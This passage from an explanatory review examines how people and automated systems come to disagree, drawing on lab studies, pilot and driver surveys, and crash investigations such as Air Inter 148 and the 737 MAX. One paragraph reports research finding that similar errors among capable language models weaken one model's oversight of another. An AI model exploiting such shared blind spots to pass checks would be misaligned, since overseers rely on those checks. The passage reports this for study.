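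Bisantz and Pritchett propose using such comparisons to predict when a person may disagree with an automated system and perhaps not rely on it. Engineers could do this before installing the system, because they need only the algorithm's output for each situation. The comparison is better at predicting disagreement than at predicting whether people will follow the system, since a pilot who disagrees with an alarm may follow it anyway.

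*Experimental Study of Collision Detection Schema Used by Pilots* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1996) gives an earlier example of such a disagreement. In a simulator, 19 people, eight of them pilots, watched a display of an aircraft approaching a parallel runway 2,000 feet away and had to press a button as soon as it seemed to be straying towards them. TCAS, the collision-warning system in airliners, uses both the distance to another aircraft and how quickly that distance is shrinking, but the participants seemed to rely mainly on how far the aircraft had moved sideways from its proper path.

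On average, they pressed the button when the two aircraft were 1,340 feet apart sideways. This distance was about the same whether the intruder came in at 45 degrees or 15, but at 160 knots an aircraft covers that sideways distance in about 7 seconds at 45 degrees and 19 seconds at 15. A rule based on time to collision would have given the alarm much earlier for the 45-degree intrusion.

After pressing the button, participants chose one of six manoeuvres, and a computer calculated the result. At the shallow angle, 4% of runs ended in a collision or near miss, compared with 42% at the sharp angle. If the participants had continued their approach in the sharp-angle runs, the figure would have been 39%.

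A TCAS-type system could therefore treat a fast-approaching aircraft at 1,500 feet as an emergency while the pilot still thought it was fine. Perhaps the participants would have used closing speed if it had been easier to see. Pritchett and Hansman tested this with displays that showed the other aircraft's heading or its predicted position 15 seconds ahead. People reacted sooner with these displays but still seemed to judge by sideways distance.

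That makes a lack of information a less likely explanation, but the participants also had to keep their own wings level in turbulence. They may have known that closing speed mattered and used the simpler rule because they were busy. Their reactions varied widely, so sideways distance describes a general tendency rather than a rule everyone followed. As with the insurance managers, the pattern shows what influenced the judgements, but not what the participants would have said about the danger if they had had time to think.

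### Disagreeing with an artificial partner

*Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) is about machines that offer their own judgement and defend it, unlike the algorithm in the studies above, which didn't talk to anyone. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues theorize that people handle a disagreement differently depending on whether they think of the AI as an advanced tool or as something like a human teammate. The theory is based partly on experiments in which people judged threats.

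One task closely resembled the tank example. Participants decided whether a human figure was a security threat, using cues in the picture and cues from a partner with access to sensors. The partner was either a person called Morgan or an AI called SentinelAI. The researchers had set the true probability of a threat for every combination of cues and taught participants which cues were strong or weak. The researchers could therefore tell when the weights a participant gave the cues were wrong, as well as when they were unusual.

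People mostly used the cues fairly sensibly, including those from the AI. There were exceptions, such as giving less weight to signs of aggression when they came from the AI than when participants could see them. The two sources might conflict if, for example, a sensor detected physiological signs of aggression in someone who looked calm.

*Expanding on the Impact of Humanness on One's Willingness to Trust* (Cumings, 2026) reports a less expected result from the same kind of task. People with an AI partner made less use of all the information, including what they could see for themselves (p < 0.05), rather than discounting the partner's information in particular. If all their weights shrank in the same proportion, $G$ would not change, because a correlation does not depend on scale. But $R$ would fall, because the same amount of random variation would make up more of each judgement. An AI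 partner could thus lower people's agreement with the correct answers without changing their view of which cues matter most.

Another experiment by Matthews and colleagues used an immersive simulation of city scenes in which a robot gave its own assessment of the threat. The researchers designed the scenes so that the robot would usually disagree with the participant. Some participants could start a scripted dialogue in which the robot justified its assessment. In one version, they also heard its "inner speech", a spoken account of how it reached its conclusion. Comparison groups received only a single message about how the robot worked or a statement that it meant well.

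Dialogue and inner speech both harmed the collaboration, although the researchers had expected them to increase trust and make people more willing to compromise. Cumings also found lower trust with inner speech in a study of this design, and the effects were large by the usual conventions.

Matthews and colleagues suggest that talking made the robot seem like a person, and a person who keeps disagreeing seems obstructive. People who thought of it as a tool could attribute its answers to the difficulty of the task. This resembles Brehmer's account of how people come to suspect one another's motives. Inner speech had positive effects in other experiments, where a physical robot cooperated with people, so constant disagreement may have made it a disadvantage here.

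This explanation is plausible, but others are possible. The scripted arguments may have been unconvincing, which would have given participants a good reason to trust the robot less. People may also judge AIs more harshly than humans in general. Cumings tested this by attributing the same workplace mistake to either a human or an AI. In preliminary results, people rated the AI's mistake as more serious in only two of ten scenarios, but they wanted harsher consequences for the AI in eight and were less willing to work with it in all ten.

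In an experiment with 432 employees, Ansari and Ghasemaghaei (*Partner or Rival?*, 2026) found that when an AI's advice conflicted more with employees' own judgement, they felt more cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas) and became more averse to the AI. The effect on dissonance was stronger when employees saw the AI as a competitor or when the decision was critical.

These results matter for measurement because a participant's reaction to a disagreement can hide what the disagreement was about. Someone who rejects the robot's assessment may have weighed the cues differently, or may have stopped listening because the robot annoyed them. A researcher could separate the two by recording each participant's judgement before the robot speaks.

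### Weights and narratives

Matthews and colleagues also distinguish disputes over how to analyse the evidence from disputes between rival narratives. In their example of the first kind, a person and a program assessing a suspicious email might use the same cues, such as spelling errors and a fake sender address, but weight them differently. They could then compare their weights, check them against known cases, and perhaps settle on values in between.

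Matthews and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a parole board deciding whether to release a prisoner. One member expects the prisoner to live with a supportive family and find work, while another expects a return to old friends and crime. Each narrative links particular people and events in a chain of causes. According to Matthews and colleagues, people can't resolve such a conflict by choosing a position halfway between the narratives, because often only one of them can be true.

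The tank has the same problem. The classifier's explanation is that the gauge has failed, so the valve should stay open. The operator thinks someone left a second inlet open, so the tank is filling faster than the pump alone could fill it and the valve should close at once. Leaving the valve half open would be wrong in both cases. It would slow production needlessly if the gauge has failed, and might still let the tank overflow if it hasn't.

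Averaging the probabilities of the two explanations is still possible, but the result can misrepresent both judgements. If the operator gives the second inlet a probability of 0.8 and the classifier gives it 0.2, the average is 0.5. That would mean not knowing which explanation is true, which is neither the operator's judgement nor the classifier's. It would be more useful to check something the explanations predict differently, such as whether the second inlet is open.

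The lens model is less suited to such conflicts because it needs many comparable situations. It can estimate how an operator usually treats a high reading, but the suspicion about the second inlet concerns one tank on one night. The operator's usual weights might be identical to the classifier's, and two people with different weights can arrive at the same story. Matthews and colleagues describe their theory as preliminary, and the boundary isn't sharp, since people can also discuss rival narratives in a detached way. The distinction is still useful for judging when a numerical compromise makes sense.

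### Many people's labels for one image

Studies using the lens model collect many judgements from each person, whereas machine learning researchers have more often collected one judgement from each of many people. In *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, Peterson and colleagues (2019) gathered about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs of subjects such as cats, ships and lorries. Almost everyone agreed about some pictures, but people disagreed about others, for instance over whether one showed a cat or a dog. Peterson and colleagues trained image classifiers on the proportion of people who chose each label, instead of on a single correct answer, and the classifiers coped better with unfamiliar images.

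The proportions look like the probabilities that Wen's cross-entropy measure needs for the person's side. But a spread across people isn't the same as one person's uncertainty. Suppose 100 operators each see the tank at 4.5 metres and choose between "overfill" and "sensor fault":

| What the operators believe | How they choose | "Overfill" | "Sensor fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give an overfill a 60% chance | In proportion to their belief | about 60 | about 40 |
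| 60 are certain of an overfill, 40 of a fault | What they believe | 60 | 40 |
| All give an overfill a 60% chance | Whatever is more likely | 100 | 0 |

The labels from the first two groups look the same, although everyone in the first group is unsure and nobody in the second is. People in the third group are all as unsure as those in the first, but they all give the same label.

Even if people choose in proportion to their beliefs, the labels can't separate doubt within people from differences between them. Let $p_i$ be the probability that operator $i$ gives to an overfill, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average. Then

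$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{variance of } p_i.$$

The left side is the spread of the labels, which is 0.24 when 60% choose "overfill". All of it comes from the operators' own doubt in the first group and from differences between operators in the second. With one label per person, we can measure only the total, not how much comes from each source.

For the same reason, nobody can treat the group's 60% as the belief of the operator on duty. If the classifier also gives an overfill a 60% chance, it matches the second group's proportions exactly but disagrees substantially with every person in it. Collecting several labels from the same operator would help only if their answers varied, and an operator who always picks the more likely option would give the same answer each time. Asking each operator for a probability is more informative.

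### Making the same mistakes

Another way to compare judges is to see whether they get the same cases wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a measure called error consistency for this. Two judges who are both usually right will agree often even if they have nothing else in common, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

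Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two judges' accuracies, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated.

Suppose the operator and the classifier are each right about 80 of 100 past tank situations. Then $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68.

| Cases both got wrong | Cases both got right | $c_{\text{obs}}$ | $\kappa$ |
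|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on altered pictures, such as silhouettes. The networks tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when their designs differed, but their mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance. A network could therefore be as accurate as a person while apparently recognising objects in a very different way. A year later, Geirhos and other colleagues found that networks trained on much larger sets of images often made errors more like people's, though a substantial gap remained.

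*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is a problem when one model is used to check another, because the checker may accept the wrong answers it would have given itself. A person whose mistakes overlap less with those of the model being checked might catch more of them, even if that person is less accurate overall than the checker.

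Error consistency requires a known correct answer, unlike the lens model's measure of agreement. It also records only whether each answer was right, so an operator and a classifier that give different wrong answers appear to agree. Situation awareness questions scored this way have the same problem. Goel and colleagues' measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account.

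### What "likely" means to people and models

When people and language models exchange judgements, they often use words instead of numbers. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* describes a 2026 paper by Mayank Kejriwal, Zhisheng Tang and Ke Shen of the University of Southern California on what people and models mean by 17 expressions, such as "almost certain", "probable" and "little chance". The researchers asked several models to give a probability for each expression in dozens of contexts and compared the answers with people's.

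The difference between people and models was statistically significant for 13 of the 17 expressions, and greatest for those in the middle of the range. People took "likely" to mean a chance of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it nearer four-fifths. People and models were close at the extremes, as with "almost certain". The models also tended to distinguish less than people do between expressions such as "likely" and "very likely".

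Suppose the tank operator types "an overfill is likely" into an AI assistant, meaning a probability of about 67%, and the assistant interprets it as 80%. If the plant's rule is to shut down the tank at 75%, the assistant will recommend a shutdown that the operator's own estimate doesn't justify. In a log of their conversation, both would use the same word, so a researcher who compared only the words would find no conflict. The researcher could also find a conflict where there is none, if the operator writes "likely" and the assistant writes "probable" but both mean the same probability.

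The models in the study included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE-4.0, which are now old, so the exact numbers may not apply to current models. But newer models aren't necessarily closer to people, since GPT-3.5 matched people's judgements better than GPT-4 did in several cases. The models' interpretations also depended on details that should be irrelevant. Replacing "they" with "he" or "she" made their estimates for some expressions almost the same in every context.

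The two-thirds figure for "likely" is an average across people, so it has the same weakness as the image labels. One operator may use "likely" for anything above 50% and another only for 80% or more, and the second would match GPT-4 better than the average person does. Kejriwal, whom Ballon interviewed, recommends that an AI system ask what the user means by such a word, or at least show its interpretation. A researcher studying operators could likewise ask for a number whenever one of them says "likely".

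## Surveys of pilots and drivers

Experiments can't show how often automation surprises people in ordinary use, because the researcher decides when something odd happens. Surveys can draw on thousands of real flights and journeys, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Survey researchers usually have no record of what the machine was doing, so they can't check whether the person was right about it.

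### Three surprises a year

*Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that automation surprises each pilot about three times a year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise per 110 flights.

The researchers asked each pilot about the last time they had said something like "What is it doing now?" or had wondered how the automation got into its current mode, so the pilots did not have to apply a technical definition. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017), a second paper on the same data, describes this question.

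This wording identifies the moment when a pilot noticed something, whether or not the pilot had misunderstood anything. One pilot described programming a new approach while already flying one, which can make the aircraft turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot wrote "It is clear why it happens", but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

Like any count of surprises, this one misses unnoticed confusions. Let $N$ be the number of confusions a pilot has in a year, $s$ the share of them that end in surprise, and $F$ the number of surprises that involve no confusion. The number of surprises the pilot can report is then

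$$R = sN + F.$$

If $F$ is 1, three reported surprises could come from four confusions, half of them noticed, or from 20, a tenth of them noticed. If a clearer display helped pilots notice more of their mistakes, $R$ could rise even though flying had become safer.

De Boer and Hurts found that surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours. Experienced pilots may be surprised less often because they get confused less often, or because they have grown used to some of the automation's behavior.

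About 90% of the surprises did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, meaning a position, speed or configuration that reduces the margin of safety. Only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft. De Boer and Dekker estimate that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

Asking pilots about their most recent surprise discourages them from picking their most dramatic one. But a harmless surprise from two months ago is easier to forget than one that disrupted an approach, so the survey may undercount surprises and overstate the share that had consequences.

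### Complacency or a frame that no longer fits

De Boer and Dekker used the pilots' answers to compare two theories of automation surprise. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed the first, about complacency and attention, in 2010. According to this theory, users grow more complacent and miss signs that something is wrong while the automation keeps working, but even a single failure may greatly reduce their trust.

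The second theory, from *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016), uses the idea of a frame, which Landman also used to explain pilots' errors in unexpected stalls. A frame affects both what people look for and how they interpret what they find. In the paper's example, a farmer, a sailor and a meteorologist watch the same weather, but look for different signs and form different pictures of it. Pilots, similarly, may explain away odd readings to fit their current frame, and they are surprised when the mismatch between the readings and the frame grows too large.

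Rankin and colleagues based their account on interviews with 20 pilots, who described 48 surprises. They warned that faulty memory and pilots' concern about their own performance could distort these descriptions, so they used the interviews to form hypotheses and did not try to count anything. The Dutch survey tests the theory on many more pilots, but it also relies on their recollections.

| Question | Answer expected from complacency | Answer expected from a failed frame | What pilots answered |
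|---|---|---|---|
| Did your trust in the system change? | It fell considerably | It often stayed the same | 59% reported no change |
| Who discovered the surprise? | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | 89% said they noticed it themselves |
| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor situation awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% named a system malfunction |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that all three results favour the second theory. The evidence on trust is moderately good. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 106 reported no change in trust, and only 17 chose 4 or more on a scale from 1 (no change) to 6 (much less trust). However, the complacency theory predicts only that trust *may* fall considerably. Also, under either theory, a pilot who realised they had pressed the wrong button would have no reason to trust the system less.

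The result on discovery is weaker evidence. De Boer and Dekker reason that complacent pilots would need an alarm or a colleague to alert them, but the aircraft can also alert them, for example by failing to descend. The survey's definition of surprise also favours cases that pilots discovered themselves, because a pilot may never have exclaimed anything if a colleague quietly corrected the mode before it had any effect.

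The statistical tests don't help to choose between the theories. They show that pilots did not spread their answers evenly across the options, but neither theory predicted an even spread.

### What pilots meant by "system malfunction"

The third comparison depends on how the researchers interpreted the pilots' own explanations of why they were surprised. Pilots could tick any of nine listed causes and add others. The most common answer, broken equipment, supports neither theory if taken literally, because broken equipment can surprise a pilot who was paying attention and fully understood it.

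De Boer and Dekker give three possible meanings for the answer "system malfunction". The system might have been broken. It might have followed a program that didn't do what the designer intended. Or it might have done what the designer intended while the pilot expected something else. They consider the last meaning the most likely, because strict certification makes faults and design errors rare in aviation. They therefore treat the answer as a sign that the pilot's mental model was faulty.

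This suspicion is reasonable because people with a faulty mental model don't know that it is faulty. They would tend to blame the machine, much as the captain did in the altitude-capture incident, instead of ticking "lack of knowledge".

But the argument from reliability is incomplete, because surprises are rare too. A pilot who is surprised three times a year and blames 63% of those surprises on a malfunction does so about twice a year, or once in roughly 180 flights. Minor faults at that rate would be enough to explain all of these answers. The relevant figure is the share of surprises that come from faults, which a low rate of faults per flight does not establish.

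Of the 180 pilots, about 113 named a malfunction and 106 reported no change in trust, so at least 39 must have done both. They may not have meant that anything was seriously wrong with the system, although a pilot could also keep trusting equipment that usually works after a single fault.

The percentages in De Boer and Dekker's paper make the comparison look more decisive than it is, because they don't all have the same base. The paper gives 63% for system malfunction, 24% for wrong manual input and 19% for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems, but only 12% for too much trust or complacency and 8% for lack of situation awareness. The last two figures are shares of the 315 reasons that pilots gave. The 63% must be a share of the 180 events, since 63% of 315 would be 198 mentions, more than one per event. The 24% and 19% appear to be shares of events too. If they were shares of reasons,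 the five causes would leave only about three mentions for all the other options.

| Cause | Mentions | Share of the 180 events | Share of the 315 reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | about 113 | 63% | 36% |
| Wrong manual input | about 43 | 24% | 14% |
| Too much trust or complacency | 38 | 21% | 12% |
| Lack of knowledge about aircraft systems | about 34 | 19% | 11% |
| Lack of situation awareness | 25 | 14% | 8% |

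On either base, pilots named too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. They mentioned the two causes that would support the complacency theory 63 times in total, and lack of knowledge about 34 times. The third comparison therefore supports the frame theory only if many of the reported malfunctions were really misunderstandings.

Answers to a separate question give the frame theory a little more support. Pilots rated how often each factor contributes to surprises in general, on a scale from 1 to 6. Lack of knowledge averaged 3.1, too much trust 2.9 and lack of situation awareness 2.6.

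None of this makes the complacency theory right. Pilots may not want to admit to complacency, and someone who wasn't paying attention can't easily report it. De Boer and Dekker similarly consider whether pilots remember positive events better, or protect their self-esteem by recalling that they noticed the problem themselves. They call this explanation "slightly far-fetched", but it seems quite plausible when the question is whose fault something was. They also acknowledge that relying on volunteers may have biased the results, particularly the estimate of three surprises a year, since pilots with a surprise to report may be more likely to respond.

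De Boer and Dekker argue that terms such as "complacency" only blame the operator. Dekker took the same position in the earlier dispute over folk models. They also call for research into individual surprises to find out whether a faulty mental model caused them. A researcher could ask each pilot what they had expected the automation to do, then check the maintenance records for a fault. Without at least asking about expectations, a researcher can't tell what a pilot who blamed a "system malfunction" believed.

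### Different answers from Brazil

Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, used questions similar to the Dutch ones. The 145 pilots who responded, most of whom flew Boeing 737s, reported an average of 2.01 mode confusions in their last year of flying, and a third of them reported none.

The average is approximate because pilots chose from ranges such as "1 to 3". Taking the midpoint of each range and counting "more than 20" as 20 gives the same average, 2.01. Under this calculation, two pilots account for 11% of all the confusions, and one of them had also said that they rarely experienced mode confusion.

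As in the Dutch survey, most pilots (81%) said they had noticed the problem themselves. But they gave quite different causes:

| Cause | Share of reasons, Dutch survey | Share of reasons, Brazilian survey |
|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 36% | 13% |
| Lack of situation or mode awareness | 8% | 19% |
| Too much trust or confidence in automation | 12% | 7% |

Pilots in Brazil cited high workload as often as lack of awareness, followed by fatigue. The difference might come from the aircraft, the pilots, the list of causes they could choose from, or the wording. "What is it doing now?" draws attention to the machine, while a question about "mode confusion" implies that the pilot was confused.

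A reader raised this problem in reply to *Questionnaire 'human interaction on the flight deck'* (Fly-Over, 2013), a forum post apparently meant to recruit pilots for the Dutch survey. The reader thought pilots should instead ask "what did I ask it to do for the anticipated situation", and wondered whether hindsight would bias their recollections. Researchers could test the effect of wording by randomly giving each version of the question to half of a group of pilots.

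The Brazilian pilots agreed more about where confusion arises. When asked which modes had confused or surprised them, they named one of three vertical navigation modes in about 60% of their answers. One was VNAV ALT, the mode that many pilots failed to correct in the Boeing 747 experiment. Albano and colleagues mention that the rules for switching between these modes are complicated and that flight manuals don't explain them well. Pilots probably also use vertical navigation a lot, so the answers don't show how confusing these modes are per hour of use.

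Asking whether something has ever happened is less useful, because almost everyone says yes. About 92% of the Brazilian pilots had experienced mode confusion at some point. In *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations*, 96% of 234 helicopter pilots had experienced startle or surprise that affected them, but some of these events, such as disorientation and tail rotor problems, need not have involved automation.

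### What drivers believe about their cars

Car owners usually get far less training than pilots, and many learn about their car's automation by using it. Safety+Health's *Most drivers confused about vehicle safety technologies* describes an older University of Iowa survey of more than 2,000 drivers, in which 40% said their vehicle had behaved unexpectedly at least once. About 65% were unsure about adaptive cruise control.

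A 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, found that 42% of Tesla Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Futurism reported this as a sign that many users think the cars are self-driving, but a driver might know that Autopilot needs supervision and still feel comfortable not supervising it.

More recently, *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars from 2021 or later about their cars' equipment. According to an equipment catalogue, all of these models came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, which helps the driver steer within the lane. But 17.1% of owners said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping assistance.

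A driver who doesn't know about lane keeping assistance might mistake a tug on the steering wheel for a fault in the car. Asking which mode is active would not properly reveal this misunderstanding, because the question assumes the driver knows the modes exist.

Mohammad and colleagues also asked the owners how confident they were. More owners were very or fully confident about lane keeping assistance (77.5%) than about adaptive cruise control (73.4%), although more were wrong about lane keeping assistance. Of the 1,487 owners, 1,152 were very or fully confident about lane keeping assistance and 437 were wrong about it, so at least 102 were confidently wrong, as defined in the grid from the section on confidence.

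The real number of mistakes is probably higher, because the study could detect only a false "no". Every car in the catalogue had both systems, so an owner who assumed that all new cars have them would always be right. Researchers would need to include cars without the systems to detect a false "yes", which could lead a driver to rely on a system the car doesn't have. The catalogue could also be wrong about a few individual cars.

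Owners who were confident and right often said they had used the system or that a dealer had explained it. Those who were confident and wrong gave these reasons less often, and more often didn't know why they were confident. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that guided first use could help. The advice is sensible, but the difference in reported use is weak evidence for it, because people who think their car lacks a system are unlikely to say they have used it.

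In *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), the AAA Foundation, a US road-safety organisation, reports a survey of 3,466 drivers about adaptive cruise control and lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. People who had bought their car new rated their current understanding of both systems higher than people who had bought theirs used. The two groups did not differ when their knowledge was tested, and both had a moderate but incomplete understanding.

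The participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform, so the results may not represent all drivers. But this doesn't easily explain why the two groups rated themselves differently when they didn't differ in what they knew. Researchers who had asked only for self-ratings would have concluded that buyers of new cars understood the systems better.

Almost three-quarters of the buyers had tried to learn about the adaptive cruise control in their main vehicle, mostly by driving with it or reading the manual. Driving corrects a false belief only when an event contradicts it. A driver who wrongly thinks the system will brake for a stationary car could use it for months on a clear motorway without finding out, and would have no surprise to report in a survey.

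## Accident investigations

A false belief about automation can go unnoticed through years of ordinary use until an accident reveals it. After an air crash, investigators usually have measurements such as speed and altitude from the flight data recorder, and what the crew said from the cockpit voice recorder. Investigators infer the pilots' beliefs from their words and actions, the manuals they had studied, and what other crews did in similar situations.

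### Air Inter 148: an angle or a rate

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was descending towards Strasbourg in cloud. It was losing 3,300 feet per minute when it should have been losing about 800, and it hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

The pilots could set the autopilot's descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed, using the same knob and display window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3", and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "33". In the approach briefing, the captain had correctly converted the slope on the chart to 3.3 degrees. The captain then apparently set those figures while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode.

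This is an inference, because the recorders stored neither the mode nor the setting. The *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (Ministry of Transport and Tourism, 1993) compared the recorded flight with simulations of both modes. The simulation in vertical speed mode closely matched the recorded descent. In angle mode, even the steepest possible setting, 9.9 degrees, gave a descent rate of only about 3,050 feet per minute.

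A second clue was the small jolt that occurs when the autopilot starts to ease off as the aircraft approaches its target rate of descent. According to the simulation, the jolt should come at 2,250 feet per minute in vertical speed mode and at 1,965 in angle mode. In the recording it came at about 2,250. Changing mode during the last turn or the descent would have caused another jolt, and the investigators found none. They concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode throughout.

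That is a convincing answer for the machine's side. The captain's side was harder, because both pilots had died and neither had said anything about the mode. The commission considered several explanations:

| Explanation | Mode the captain believed was active | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| The captain forgot to change mode, or pressed the wrong button | Angle | Quite probable |
| The captain entered the briefed number without thinking about its unit | Vertical speed | Quite probable |
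| The captain spun the knob to a rough value and forgot to correct it | Vertical speed | Possible, but not very probable |
| The control panel was faulty | Either, depending on the fault | Not very probable |

It was easy to press the wrong button. A button next to the knob switched the altitude display between metres and feet, and it was identical to the button that changed the mode.

Only the first explanation is certainly a case of mode confusion. In the second, the captain would have answered correctly if someone had asked which mode was active. But both explanations predict the same setting, the same descent and the same silence about the mode, so the commission couldn't choose between them. The captain had briefed an angle, and the airline's standard procedure called for angle mode before the turn. This perhaps slightly favours the first explanation, but the second also depends on the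 captain remembering the number from the briefing.

The investigators had more success in narrowing the list. They thought it very unlikely that the crew had dived deliberately to get below the cloud, since neither pilot mentioned such a plan and both knew there was high ground below. The third explanation would require quite a coincidence, with a rough spin of the knob stopping at exactly the figures in the briefing, though it was physically possible because one full turn changed the setting by 3,200 feet per minute. The match with the briefing is probably the best evidence of what was on the captain's mind, but it connects the setting only to the number 3.3 and not to a unit.

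Experience with other A320s also suggested that a crew error was more likely than a fault. Reported incidents suggested that crews made this kind of mistake, and failed to notice it for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours. The known fault in the control panel occurred about once in a million flying hours. The comparison is rough because it is based on a single faulty panel and on reported incidents.

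Whichever explanation is right, neither pilot corrected the descent. The vertical speed needle was at its limit, and amber, for about 40 seconds. The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before the crash, and so had evidently noticed that the aircraft was going too fast. The commission took this as a sign that the captain was almost totally confident the autopilot was doing what the captain thought it had been set to do. That is plausible, but a busy pilot could also have dealt with the speed without thinking about the autopilot. About 15 seconds before impact, the captain said, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend". If "it" was the aircraft, the captain may have begun to suspect a problem, but the investigators couldn't be sure what the remark referred to.

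### Turkish Airlines 1951: what the manuals left out

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of Schiphol airport in Amsterdam, killing nine people, including the three pilots. While the aircraft was still at about 2,000 feet, its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a reading of minus seven feet. The autothrottle, which controls the engines' thrust, used this false reading and cut the thrust to idle, as it normally would just before touchdown. The autopilot used a different altimeter and kept following the approach path, raising the nose as the aircraft slowed.

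*Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), written for the Dutch Safety Board, explains why this looked normal to the crew. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, which left it too high. The crew needed to descend and slow down at the same time, which requires idle thrust, so for 70 seconds the aircraft's behaviour matched what they wanted.

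The display showed the word "RETARD", which could mean either an idle descent or the last moments of a landing. A pilot could reasonably have read it as confirmation that all was well. An eye tracker would have been little help, because a pilot who looked at the label and understood it in the ordinary way would still have been wrong.

The speed then fell below the selected landing speed and kept falling for about 30 seconds while the crew finished the landing checklist. There was no sudden change to notice. People are bad at noticing when something doesn't happen, and the crew had to realise that the speed had not stopped falling and that the label had not changed.

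Wen's formulas are also hard to apply to this accident because they give the machine a single interpretation. The autothrottle's program treated the aircraft as landing, while the autopilot's treated it as still on approach. The pilots' interpretation matched one system's but not the other's, and no display showed them that the two systems conflicted.

The pilots knew about a problem with the altimeter. Earlier in the descent, the landing gear warning had sounded several times for no good reason, and the captain had said "Radio altimeter". But the manuals and training available to 737 pilots didn't mention that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter, even when the right autopilot was flying. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, and Dekker found no sign that more experience would have revealed this. According to Dekker, the crew had learned what researchers call a "buggy"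 mental model, one that is incomplete or wrong. They would have believed that using the right autopilot protected them from the faulty left altimeter.

The manuals are good evidence for part of this argument, because the pilots probably didn't know a fact that appeared in no manual or course. It is less certain that they falsely believed they were protected, because they may never have considered which altimeter the autothrottle used. Dekker is cautious at first, writing that the crew "may have set up the cockpit" to isolate the problem, but in the findings he presents this possibility as something the crew believed.

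Two details make a deliberate plan less likely. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat, which is an ordinary reason to use the right autopilot. About three minutes before the crash, someone also tried to engage the left autopilot, which would have been strange if the crew were trying to keep the left altimeter out of the system. Neither detail weakens Dekker's main point that the pilots had no way of knowing about the connection that mattered.

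### The 737 MAX: a function the pilots had not heard of

The Schiphol crew knew their aircraft had an autothrottle, but not where it got its data. The crew of Lion Air 610 had apparently never heard of the function that was counteracting their control inputs. Their Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines 302, the same type of aircraft, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

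On both flights, the flight-control software MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. A few seconds after the pilots corrected this, MCAS did it again. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the Lion Air captain countered MCAS, which was pushing the nose down, more than 20 times with a switch that tilts the tail the other way. The first officer searched the handbook for the checklist on unreliable airspeed, then took over control from the captain and made corrections that were too small. Using the switch shows that the captain wanted the nose up, but not what the captain thought was pushing it down. The search for the checklist suggests that the crew were treating the problem as one of faulty instruments, which was partly true.

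The pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, so this would not be a conflict under Castelfranchi's definition, which requires each side to know that their goals contradict. Wen's definition requires only that the two sides take the same observation to mean different things, and there is a good case that they did. The faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the captain's controls. MCAS acted as if the aircraft were close to a stall, while the captain kept raising the nose and so apparently didn't believe the warning. The disagreement was about whether the aircraft was close to a stall, so the captain didn't need to know about MCAS to disagree.

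"Mode confusion" fits this case less well, because the pilots had no belief about MCAS that could be wrong. At most, they may have had a general belief that nothing would keep pushing the nose down while the autopilot was off. Wen's distance between two sets of probabilities doesn't capture this either. It treats a crew that had never heard of MCAS the same as a crew that had considered MCAS and ruled it out, because both would give it a probability of zero, even though only the second crew could reconsider.

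People who lack the right explanation tend to use the closest one they know. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta with the same fault. Without knowing the cause, they stopped the problem by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail, and they landed safely. Afterwards, the captain reported that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction. That was a sensible guess, because speed trim is an older function that, like MCAS, tilts the tail. The captain's report is unusually direct evidence of how a pilot interpreted MCAS, and it exists because the flight ended well.

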